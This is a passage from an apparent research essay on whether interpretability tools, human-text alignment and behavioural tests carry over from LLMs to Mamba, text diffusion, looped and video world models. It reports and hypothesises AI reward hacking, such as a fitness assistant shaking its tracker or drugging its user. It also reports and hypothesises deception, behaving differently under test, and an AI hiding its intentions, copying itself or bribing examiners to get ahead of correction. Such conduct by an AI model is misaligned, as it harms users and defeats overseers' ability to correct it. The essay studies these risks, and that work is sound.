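Paulo and colleagues' last experiment is the most relevant to safety, because it tested whether a probe can find the truth when a model gives a false answer. They trained versions of Mamba and the transformer to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They trained probes to recognise correct answers on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", then tried them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best type of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. On two of the eleven tasks,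 both arithmetic, the probes scored close to 0.5 with either model.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the places where Mamba retrieves a fact. They used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and record its internal activity.
2. Run it again with Pelé in place of Jordan, so that "basketball" becomes unlikely.
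3. Repeat the second run, but replace one piece of activity with the matching piece from the first.

If p is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the effect of that piece is

(p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

The result is 0 if the piece makes no difference and 1 if it fully restores the original answer. Across 400 facts, the effects were strongest in the early and middle layers at the end of the subject's name and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in transformers.

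Sharma and colleagues then tried to change what Mamba recalled by making a small edit to one table of weights. After such an edit, a model might answer that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England. In a transformer, researchers edit a kind of block that Mamba lacks, so the team tried three of Mamba's weight tables instead. Edits to any of the three could work in a range of early and middle layers, but edits to the table that produces each block's output worked best.

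Cutting connections between words was harder. Mamba blends neighbouring tokens before they enter its state, so the researchers couldn't easily remove one word's influence on a single later word. They could only block its influence on all later words at once. This cruder test suggested that information flows much as it does in a transformer, but they could no longer tell what the last word of the prompt contributed.

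### Whether different networks learn the same features

A tool may work on two networks and find quite different things in each. Researchers would then have to start their analysis again with each new architecture, even if their tools still worked.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a Mamba model with 130 million weights to Pythia, a transformer with 160 million weights trained on the same text. They found almost no similarity between the two models' individual neurons. They then trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models, with 24,576 features per layer, and ran a million tokens through them. For each feature in Pythia, they searched for the feature elsewhere whose activity correlated with it most closely.

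| Where the researchers looked for a match | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with a second set of sparse autoencoders | 0.81 |

Switching to a different architecture therefore reduced the match only slightly more than retraining the same one. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so the search had twice as many candidates. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers think such pairs often share a theme but differ in how strongly they respond to particular examples.

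*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) reports a far closer match between Mamba and a smaller Pythia, with 99.98% of Mamba's features near the top of the similarity scale. Nagaraj calls this preliminary support for the idea that different networks learn the same features. I put little weight on this result because even two sets of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model fell well short of a perfect match in the earlier study. That study did measure similarity differently, however.

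*Towards Universality* also traced one complete mechanism. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada", a language model tends to predict "Lovelace" next. Transformers do this with two attention heads (separate units of attention within a layer). One links each word to the word before it, and the other uses that link to find what followed the word last time. Mamba gets the same result by merging neighbouring tokens, storing the pair in its state and retrieving it later. It stores the information one position late, and the researchers don't know why.

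The method of tracing mechanisms and the general idea of what to look for both carried over to Mamba. Researchers couldn't reuse the detailed map, because the parts that carry out this mechanism in a transformer don't exist in Mamba. This is only one simple mechanism, and nobody has shown that the same holds for something as complicated as making a plan.

### Text diffusion and looped models

Text diffusion models raise a different problem, because they go over the same passage many times. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of them, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to decide whether to train the autoencoders on the visible words or on the blanks still to be filled. They also had to choose how to steer a model that works in 30 steps. They repeated the intervention at every step, on the whole passage in one model and only on the remaining blanks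 in the other.

With these changes, the method worked well. One way to test a sparse autoencoder is to replace the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and see how much worse the model's predictions become. They nearly always get worse in an ordinary LLM, but in Dream's early layers they sometimes got slightly better. Steering was also often more effective in Dream. The steering score reflects how strongly the intended concept appeared in the text and how fluent the text remained. In the deepest layer tested, Dream's best score was 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen, a similar-sized LLM. Qwen did better in one middle layer, with 0.14 against 0.11. Dream's advantage may come partly from the repeated chances to intervene rather than from clearer features.

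Sparse autoencoders could also track how Dream's features changed as it filled in the blanks. On 800 school maths questions, Dream got only 8% right when it filled them in random order, and its features changed little from step to step. When it started with the blanks it could predict most confidently, it got up to 59% right, and its features changed more at the beginning and soon settled. The researchers suggest that such patterns could help people choose a better order.

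These tools seem to need even less adaptation for looped models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) found that in many of these models each layer's activity settles to a fixed value, so the network then repeats the same cycle on every loop. Within each loop, the layers tend to divide the work much as they do in an ordinary transformer. Research on ordinary transformers should therefore help people understand looped models.

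The logit lens also has a natural equivalent in looped models. *Inside the Loop* (2026) stops small looped models after a chosen number of loops and applies their own output step. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tries this on Geiping and colleagues' larger looped model, both directly and after sending the unfinished state through the model's closing layers.

Both kinds of model closely resemble today's LLMs. Dream, LLaDA and the looped models all use attention, have a residual stream and produce text.

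### Video world models

World models that learn from video are a harder test because they have no words to match their features to. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines two model families. V-JEPA 2 predicts abstract summaries of a scene, as LeCun recommends, and VideoMAE-v2 fills in missing parts of the picture.

The researchers showed the models pairs of videos that were identical until something impossible happened in one, such as an object vanishing. They trained a probe on each layer to tell which video showed the impossible event. In V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than chance until about a third of the way through the network, where their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, so examining only the last layer would have missed the best evidence.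 In a second experiment, with simulated videos of a rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed in the earliest layers but its direction only from about a third of the way through.

Probes therefore work on these models, but steering is more difficult. In a language model, researchers can often change a behaviour by pushing the activity along one or a few directions. To change the direction of motion in the video models, Joseph and colleagues had to coordinate changes along dozens. The information about motion was also almost entirely separate from the information that distinguished possible events from impossible ones. These findings suggest that the models have no single, compact "physics engine" that researchers could monitor.

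The logit lens in its usual form can't work on V-JEPA 2, because the model has no vocabulary to convert its activity into. The model doesn't show its predictions as pictures either, and *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes this loss of visible output as a direct result of the design. Developers can read what an LLM writes, but they would have to build a tool to see any of the predictions of a world model like this. Yet the same general approach may make the model's activity more useful to probe. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a study in which a video model's activity became informative about actions because the model was trained on prediction rather than on reconstructing the picture.

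Joseph and colleagues also studied only the encoder, the part of V-JEPA 2 that turns video into vectors, and not the separate part that predicts what happens next. If a system chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, overseers would most want to read those predictions, and this experiment doesn't show whether they could.

### Why representations might converge

Optimists think so much carries over because any system that predicts the world well has to keep track of what is in it. Different networks trained on the same world should therefore end up with similar representations. If this is right, interpretability researchers are partly studying the structure of the world, and a new architecture wouldn't make their work useless.

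Some evidence comes from embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a piece of text. Two models give the same text quite different vectors, but researchers have managed to translate between them without using pairs of vectors for the same text. They matched the overall arrangement of one model's vectors to that of the other, much as someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same country by their coastlines. This is possible only if the two arrangements are similar.

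If the same held for a future system's internal activity, people could translate that activity into an LLM's representations and then into English, even if the system had never learned from words. But the evidence so far comes from models that summarise text. A system that understood something no LLM does would also have representations with no counterpart in an LLM. The translation might then be fluent but wrong, and people would have no written reasoning to check it against.

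Sharma and colleagues suggest a different reason for the similarities they found. A model that reads from left to right can't identify a subject until it reaches the end of the subject's name, which is also when looking up facts about the subject becomes useful. They suspect this is why Mamba and transformers both retrieve facts at that point. If so, at least some of the similarity comes from the training task, and an architecture trained on a different task might not share it. They expect the pattern to hold for future models that write from left to right. That excludes world models and may exclude text diffusion models.

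*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) questions how far the similarity goes even among language models. On a measure where 1 means two sets of representations have the same structure, the models scored 0.875 before they settled on an answer and 0.274 afterwards. The drop occurred in a narrow band of layers. The paper concludes that findings about how models take in text and recall facts should carry over, but findings about reasoning in the late layers probably won't. It also found that some features the models share have no effect on their answers.

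This is a serious problem for safety, because being able to tell what a new AI is about to do matters much more than whether it represents Paris in a familiar way. Still, these scores come from comparisons between particular language models, and two models can both be readable even if they reach the same decision in different ways. Researchers might have to study each model's late layers separately.

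Even small changes within the transformer family can make these tools less effective. Many newer models save memory by letting several attention heads share keys and values. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that intervening on the most influential head changed 43% to 63% of answers in models without this sharing, but only 20% in models with it. Most published work on attention heads used models without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar difficulty with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. If researchers patch the activity in one layer, later layers may send tokens through different parts, making it hard to tell whether the patch itself or the new route affected the answer.

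### What these experiments leave open

The recurrent and diffusion models in these experiments have at most about 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading LLMs. All the systems are neural networks trained by similar methods, and most learned from text. The tests are therefore good evidence about the candidates closest to today's LLMs, but weak evidence about brain-like AGI, whose learning algorithm nobody knows. They also provide little evidence about designs meant to be readable from the start, which may not need the same tools.

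Tools that work on a new architecture also keep their existing weaknesses. *Towards Universality* acknowledges that sparse autoencoders capture only some of a model's features and may blend several into one. Rare features could differ between architectures without anyone noticing, and a plan to deceive people might well depend on rare features. If people can't yet use these tools to show that a transformer is safe, the tools won't be enough to show that its successor is safe either.

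Systems that keep learning pose a further problem, because they change after people have studied them. *DLM-Scope* tested a mild version of this by comparing two sets of sparse autoencoders on the finished Dream model, one trained before Dream learned to follow instructions and one trained afterwards. In most layers, the earlier set worked almost as well as the later one. In the deepest layer, it failed to capture what had changed, and replacing the layer's activations with its reconstruction made the model's predictions much worse.

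Instruction training is a single, planned change, so developers can pause afterwards to retrain their tools. They would have no such pause with an AI that learned from everything it did. They could repeat the reconstruction test regularly to find out when a tool had gone out of date, but the AI might start behaving differently between tests. And if thousands of copies each learned from their own experience, finding no problems in one copy would no longer show that the others were safe.

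## Would a new kind of AI still learn human values from human text?

People would have less need to inspect an AI's internals if they could expect its goals to roughly match its developers' goals. Some researchers think LLMs are unusually close to this match because they learn from human writing. A new kind of AI might lack that advantage even if it were trained on just as much human writing.

### Why human text may make alignment easier

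*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* (2026), a short essay by the forum writer 307th, argues that developers got lucky with LLMs because an LLM learns to talk, and learns a lot about what people value, long before it could take control from anyone. Developers therefore don't have to write down a definition of good behaviour. They make some good answers more likely, and the model usually generalises from these to similar cases.

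Partway through training, they can also ask the model whether the training is giving it bad drives. 307th thinks this could work because the drives wouldn't yet be deeply rooted, but accepts that it might not. The answer is useful only if the model can detect its own drives and reports them honestly.

Researchers in the 2010s expected teaching human values to AI to be harder. The leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, according to *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the publication Transformer. Nobody knew how to teach human values to a system like AlphaGo Zero. Pre-training on human text seemed to remove much of the difficulty. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety at Redwood Research, says models now understand human values more or less from the start. He left the field because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David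 Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Garriga-Alonso is also optimistic because AI has improved smoothly and new models need a lot of capital, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Neither this reason nor the one about human text would hold if a new method learned from something other than text and improved abruptly on cheap hardware.

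Other researchers doubt that the problem is nearly solved even for LLMs. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt told Transformer that a lot of methods start to break down once models are superhuman.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Byrnes agrees that today's LLMs are mostly nice, and he thinks imitation explains it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes pre-training as a strange process that turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next word in a human text is "sorry", training makes the model more likely to write "sorry" in that situation. The model doesn't need a reason to copy people. Friendly behaviour in human writing usually isn't the first step of a plot, so the same is usually true of the model's friendliness.

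Brains don't automatically copy the behavior they observe. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to, perhaps because they admire the skateboarder. If they despise the skateboarder, they may become less likely to try it.

Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, who queues for ice cream. An observer learns that people in the queue get ice cream. If the observer doesn't already want ice cream, this gives them no reason to join. Most people also feel some pull to fit in, or some sympathy if Ahmed looks sad. But Byrnes thinks those reactions come from innate social drives that an AI wouldn't have unless somebody built them in.

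A new kind of AI would still learn about human values from human text, but the text wouldn't make it share them. It could read everything people have written, and predict better than any psychologist what would upset them, without caring whether they were upset.

Byrnes claims that about 99% of an LLM's ability comes from imitation. To illustrate, he makes up rough numbers for a model's chance of producing a difficult proof.

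| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pre-training | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 10 times |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 30 times |

Pre-training contributes 47 factors of ten and the two later stages about 2.5, so pre-training accounts for 95% of the total. But someone using the model would mostly notice the last step, which raises its success rate from almost zero to nearly a third. This count also measures only the source of the model's ability, and its motives may have a different source. A small change late in training could have a large effect on what a model tries to do.

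### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Suppose an AI founds a company and runs it successfully for years. Random actions would almost never achieve that, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who can do such things, or it searches for actions that lead to results it wants, which he calls consequentialism.

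Humanity invented language, science and industry without anyone giving it training data, and he thinks an AI that did the same would have to rely on consequentialism, choosing actions for their results. A search for actions that achieve a goal will also find lies and threats when they are effective. Unless developers find a way to prevent it, he expects such an AI to treat people as obstacles or resources, and to act kindly only while that serves its goals.

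By this argument, LLMs don't offer lasting safety either. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new paradigm, but says that LLMs modified to reach it would also have to draw on consequentialism and would become ruthless in the same way. If so, a new paradigm would make things worse mainly by removing the benefit of imitation earlier, at a level of capability where an LLM would still be fairly safe.

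### A reward that goes wrong

A system trained purely by reinforcement gets its desires from its reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens. Byrnes discusses a fitness assistant in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Suppose a tracker on the user's wrist supplies the data, and the assistant's reward for each day is

R = steps recorded / 10,000 + hours of sleep recorded / 8

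Here is how two plans would score, with invented numbers.

| Plan | Steps recorded | Sleep recorded | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuade the user to walk more and go to bed earlier | 8,000 | 7 hours | 1.68 |
| Attach the tracker to a paint shaker by day and drug the user at night | 100,000 | 8 hours | 11 |

The developers could ignore any steps above 10,000, but the second plan's reward would only drop to 2, which is still higher than 1.68. If they then made the tracker check for a pulse, the assistant might force the user to exercise. Each fix blocks one bad plan but leaves the one with the next highest reward.

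Real systems have already done harmless versions of this. An AI playing a boat-racing game drove its boat in circles to score points instead of finishing the race. Another AI, playing Tetris, paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

Even a perfect reward function might not produce the intended goal. The systems Byrnes has in mind plan with a value function, a learned estimate of how good a plan will turn out to be. This estimate can be wrong about plans unlike any the system has tried. Similarly, people may refuse an addictive drug, even though their brains would reward it, because they don't want to become addicts. Refusing is sensible for a person, but an AI that avoided experiences because they might change its goals would alarm its developer. Byrnes thinks this problem is narrower than many researchers assume, because if a system keeps learning, the reward corrects a mistaken estimate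 as soon as the system acts on it. The danger lies in irreversible actions, such as the system editing its own reward function, and in things it deliberately never tries.

### Why a trained judge might not solve it

Developers of LLMs don't write their rewards as crude formulas. They often train a second network on human judgements and use its scores as the reward, so it seems natural to do the same for a new kind of AI. But for an LLM, the score is usually only part of what training maximises. In a common version, the full quantity is

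average score − β × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved from those it had before this stage, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. The penalty keeps the model close to behaviour it learned from people. If developers push too hard for a high score, an LLM can output something like "bean bean bean", because the judge happens to give nonsense a high score.

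Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a brain-like AGI couldn't be made safe by keeping it close to its starting behaviour, because that behaviour wouldn't be human-like and the restriction would stop it from learning much. It would also be much better than today's systems at reaching goals by trial and error, so if the judge scoring it were flawed, it would competently pursue a strange goal instead of producing harmless nonsense. And a judge that scores only what it can observe gives the same score to an AI that behaves well and one that misbehaves without getting caught.

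### The dispute over the Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton propose a way to keep adjusting the reward. A network would combine many measurements into a single score, depending on what the user asked for. In a simple version with measurements m₁, m₂ and so on, this would be

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

The agent would learn to maximise the reward r, while a second, slower process changed the weights w to make the user more satisfied. If an agent set to make paperclips began to alarm people, this second process would change the weights in response to their distress, long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people set goals for each other and revise those goals when somebody exploits them.

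They see other safety benefits too. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. It would also have to wait for real events, such as the results of a drug trial, which could slow its self-improvement. But they acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in, and that moving away from human ways of thinking could make AI harder to interpret. They also say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

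Their proposal may be put into practice. Silver has left Google DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website.

Byrnes replies that the adjustment doesn't help if every available setting is dangerous. He pictures a system that chooses among 100 different signals and calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit". For example, suppose the fitness assistant's developers keep the cap on steps and add up to one point for the user's satisfaction. The honest plan then totals 2.58, including 0.9 from a contented user. The other plan scores higher, at 3, because a user whom the assistant has threatened gives the full point.

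He accepts that developers can fix such problems today by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this method to work for years and to yield impressive, profitable products. The method would fail once a system could foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. A system told to help someone learn Spanish over five years might copy itself and collect money, in case it later needed to hire tutors or bribe the examiner.

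The disagreement is largely about timing. Silver and Sutton's method needs people to notice a problem while they can still correct it, and they don't explain how to ensure that. But Byrnes hasn't shown that every possible combination of signals is dangerous. He gives examples and invites them to write a reward function he can't find a way to exploit. His claim is also hard to test in advance, because on his account a flawed system would respond well to correction until it became capable enough to resist.

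One compromise would be to reward only short-term results, such as better fitness over the next hour. An agent with that goal would have little reason to seize power. Google DeepMind researchers have studied a related method called MONA that discourages long-term strategies people don't understand. Byrnes thinks it would limit an AI's abilities too much, and long-term planning is one of the main things Silver and Sutton want from their agents.

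### Whether developers could build in social drives

The obvious objection to Byrnes's argument is that most people aren't ruthless, even though he thinks they also learn by reinforcement and pursue long-term goals. He accepts this, and it is why he thinks the problem has a solution. He attributes human decency to innate social drives, which he thinks more than 95% of people have. A person without these drives can still become an expert on other people's feelings. Byrnes cites attempts to teach psychopaths empathy that only made them better at faking it.

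He guesses in *Foom & Doom 2* that the parts of the genome responsible for compassion and the wish to follow norms are equivalent to dozens to hundreds of lines of code. AI developers would have an advantage over evolution because they could write these drives directly rather than rely on selection.

Nobody knows what those lines are. Byrnes suspects that they depend on both what the brain is thinking and what the person does. Guilt works a bit like this, since someone can feel it while planning a lie that nobody will ever discover. An AI with a similar reward would need something like a probe that reads its plans and feeds the result into its training. That would address the problem of an AI that learns only to avoid getting caught, but only if the probe kept working as the AI's ways of thinking changed.

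Human social drives might not be enough to make an AI care about people. A commenter on *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* asked whether simulated brains that played and talked with each other might learn something like human values without learning to care about the intellectually weak. Another replied that people care for weaker members of their group because this helped their ancestors, and that a superintelligence would have no such history. Developers would have to copy the drives and also make sure that the AI applied them to humans.

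### A successor that starts from an LLM

For much of his argument, Byrnes assumes that the new AI learns without imitation. Brain-like AGI as he defines it does learn this way, but a company with a good LLM would have little reason to stop using it. Silver and Sutton themselves suggest that an agent could use an LLM to choose actions or imagine their consequences. Such an agent could begin with human-like habits and then learn from experience.

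A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that an LLM might keep human-like goals as it became more capable. People invent new things by pursuing results, but their social instincts restrain them. If an LLM has acquired something like those instincts from text, perhaps they could restrain it too as it pursues results.

Byrnes imagines millions of LLMs in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new science, they need some way to decide which ideas to keep, or their errors will accumulate. He thinks only a test based on results can do this indefinitely. Over time, a growing share of what the LLMs know comes from that test rather than from human text.

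This account is reasonable about their knowledge but less convincing about their motives. A person can replace nearly everything they learned at school and still be kind. Byrnes would say that innate drives keep renewing a person's kindness, and that LLMs have nothing equivalent. It isn't known whether habits learned from text would survive so much further learning. The commenter thought such a system could probably be built, but that developers would be likely to make it ruthless by accident.

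### What reinforcement learning is already doing to LLMs

Current models offer an early test because developers now train them heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which Byrnes expects to weaken the effect of human text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a pre-trained model's behaviour is friendly and stays friendly, 5% is friendly only until betrayal would benefit the model, and 35% is rude or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes the rude or incoherent behaviour, but raters can't tell the other two kinds apart, so these grow to about 92% and 8% and their ratio stays at 12 to 1. Training on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating that the checker misses, so the ratio falls.

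Byrnes's evidence for this in 2025 was partly his general theory and partly reports from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, and he didn't measure any of it. Some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks, which developers can fix. He said at the time that companies would probably soon fix the blatant dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 without new ideas.

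The evidence since then is mixed. Transformer reports that researchers have got models to blackmail, deceive and cheat, but they designed the experiments to bring out this behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is. More worryingly, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. But GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, though its reasoning was also harder to monitor. None of these cases isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, since the models differ in other ways too.

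It is also unclear how far this training has moved models away from human text. DeepSeek's model began to mix languages as it trained, so at least the style of its reasoning became less human. But Byrnes cites several papers from 2025 that suggest such training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. A commenter objected that those findings may not hold for long as developers do more of this training. If the commenter is right, the advantage 307th describes could fade without any change of architecture.

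### Whether instruction and refusal training carries over

State-space, recurrent and text diffusion models should still get most of the benefit of learning from human text, since developers can train them on the same material and in the same stages as transformers. Most of the sparse autoencoders trained on Dream, a text diffusion model, before it learned to follow instructions still worked afterwards. This fits the idea that later training selects among behaviours a model has already learned, although it doesn't show how reliably Dream refuses harmful requests.

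Paulo and colleagues found that refusal was hard to shift by steering in both Mamba and a similar transformer. This is a weaker hint, because steering changes a model's activity while it runs, whereas refusal training changes its weights.

The same training could leave different gaps in different architectures. If an ordinary LLM starts its answer with a refusal, it usually keeps refusing. But someone could give a text diffusion model most of a harmful answer and leave only the crucial details blank, and a habit of starting with a refusal wouldn't help there. A recurrent model might lose a rule from its running state during a long conversation, whereas a transformer could look it up again. Developers would need to test each design for such failures, even if every design had learned from the same text and examples of good behaviour.

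## Could today's tests and language models help make a different system safe?

Much of the work that makes LLMs safer might still be useful if a different kind of AI replaced them. Tim Hua, an LLM alignment researcher, makes the fullest case for this and describes two ways it could happen. In direct transfer, researchers apply existing tests and experiments to the new system. In indirect transfer, well-aligned LLMs help people study, train and supervise it. Hua assumes that the new system is at least as capable as today's LLMs but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do particular things. He has a stake in the answer because he was planning to work on LLM alignment and wanted to know whether that work would keep its value.

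### Tests that need only inputs and outputs

A behavioural test puts a system in a situation and records what it does. Testers don't need to know how the system works, so they can give an LLM and its successor the same tests for dangerous abilities, for deception and for good behaviour that stops when nobody is watching. Much of the testing software would also carry over, including Petri, an open-source tool that simulates multi-turn scenarios to draw out bad behaviour.

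Many tests assume that the system uses language. Petri's scenarios, for example, would need rewriting for a robot that can't hold a conversation. Several tests in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compare the probabilities that a model gives to different answers, and a new design might not produce such probabilities.

Some precautions don't depend on a system's design. Developers can cut any program off from the internet, limit the files it can open and record what it does.

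### Repeating an experiment on a deliberately flawed model

Researchers sometimes train a model to have a known flaw, then check whether their methods can find it. Hua thinks they could repeat most recent experiments of this kind on a different system. An experiment on hidden objectives would work roughly like this:

1. One team trains the system to exploit a flaw in the judge that scores it, such as a preference for long answers.
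2. A second team receives the system without being told about the flaw.
3. The second team questions the system, studies its behaviour and examines its internal activity.
4. The researchers compare the second team's conclusion with the truth and see which methods helped.

Suppose the new system is a household robot that plans with a world model. The first team would need a flaw that shows up in the robot's actions. For example, the part that judges its work might count a room as clean whenever the camera sees no mess, so the robot learns to push rubbish under the bed. Because the robot couldn't answer questions, the second team would have to watch it in many different rooms and train new probes on its internal activity. The researchers could keep the experiment's design, but they would have to rebuild most of the tools.

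Researchers would have less to rebuild for an experiment on reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward by cheating. If the new system can write code, they could give it the same cheatable programming tasks they gave an LLM.

Results from LLMs might not hold for a different system. Anthropic found that steps to reduce reward hacking in LLMs also reduced deception and sabotage, according to *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025), possibly because LLMs are trained on a lot of text about people who both cheat and lie. A system trained without such text might cheat on its tasks without becoming deceptive in other ways, or become deceptive without any cheating to warn its developers.

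### Whether the results would mean the same thing

Hua accepts that a new system might generalise differently from an LLM, applying what it learned to new situations in other ways. A personality test that reliably detects flattery in LLMs might then not predict the new system's behaviour at all. Such predictions are already unreliable for LLMs. In one of Hua's own studies, a measure of LLMs' values only sometimes predicted their behaviour in new situations unrelated to safety.

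Researchers could recheck each test by comparing its results with what the new system later does. This works for flattery, which is common and fairly harmless, but not for an attempt to seize power, because nobody can safely wait to see whether the test was right.

The new system might also be better at recognising tests. Hua and his colleagues built a harmless version of this problem by training an LLM to add a certain kind of note to its code during tests but not in ordinary use. Researchers could train a new system the same way and check whether their methods for detecting this behaviour still worked.

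Thane Ruthenis rejected most of this reasoning in 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. He argues that the dangerous systems are those that can, like humans, plan secretly towards a goal. In his view LLMs lack this ability, which is why they are safe and also why they fall short of AGI. Studying them to learn how to align AGI would be like studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win a moral debate with a person.

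Ruthenis is particularly worried about a case where researchers correctly conclude that their current systems are safe, then make a small change to the architecture to remove a limitation. The change also removes whatever made the systems safe, but the researchers don't check again because they still think of the result as an LLM with a minor improvement.

That is a good reason to repeat safety tests after every change of design, but his claim about LLMs now looks too strong. Hua describes the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face as an attempt to cheat on a test. The models took many steps towards a result that nobody had asked for, so LLMs do provide some evidence about the behaviour that worries Ruthenis, even though this attack wasn't a secret plan to take over the world.

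A reviewer of his essay agreed that findings about one kind of AI don't automatically apply to another, but thought he had overstated the point. The reviewer argued that a network that learns to predict what people write must also predict their decisions, and might develop goals of its own in the process. The reviewer also thought systems this capable probably share some important methods with the human brain.

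The same reviewer argued that the good behaviour of LLMs should give us little comfort. The usual argument for catastrophe applies only when an AI has a complex goal, faces situations its developers can't simulate well, and is capable enough to make a disastrous mistake in them. The reviewer judged that no existing system met all these conditions. If so, the theories that predict disaster later also predict roughly the good behaviour seen so far.

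### Testing a system that keeps learning

A test of ability shows only what a system can do on the day of the test. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during the test and work it out afterwards. He imagines asking a superintelligence about cryptocurrency when its training didn't cover the subject. It might know nothing at first, then spend a day reading and experimenting and understand it better than any expert. Testing such a system for hacking skills in its first week could be just as misleading.

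Developers could instead test how fast the system learns. They might give it a harmless subject it hasn't seen before, measure its progress over several days, and use the result to decide how often to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities. For example, if the system can master a subject in a day, weekly tests would be too infrequent.

This problem could arise before any radical change in architecture. Hua's list of the alternatives closest to today's LLMs includes models that gain most of their abilities by adding to a stored memory while their weights stay the same.

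### Language models as alignment researchers

The best recent evidence for indirect transfer comes from a study by Chen and colleagues that Anthropic published in August 2026. They asked whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten known failures in other models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and tried again. They weren't allowed to train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

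On each test b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed(b) = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model behaved well in 40% of cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. A geometric mean falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on only one test.

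The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The comparison also favours the agents, because they could revise their methods while each person had one attempt and at most eight hours, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

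Another experiment resembled the situation people would face with a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet on a general index of ability (158 against 156). In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, the researchers used Petri both to choose the winning method and to measure its success, so this result is weaker evidence than results from unseen tests.

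An earlier experiment is another reason for caution. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. On a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full ability, the copies scored 0.97 and two human researchers scored 0.23. According to The Decoder, the gain then disappeared in production.

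### Why the results might not carry over to a new architecture

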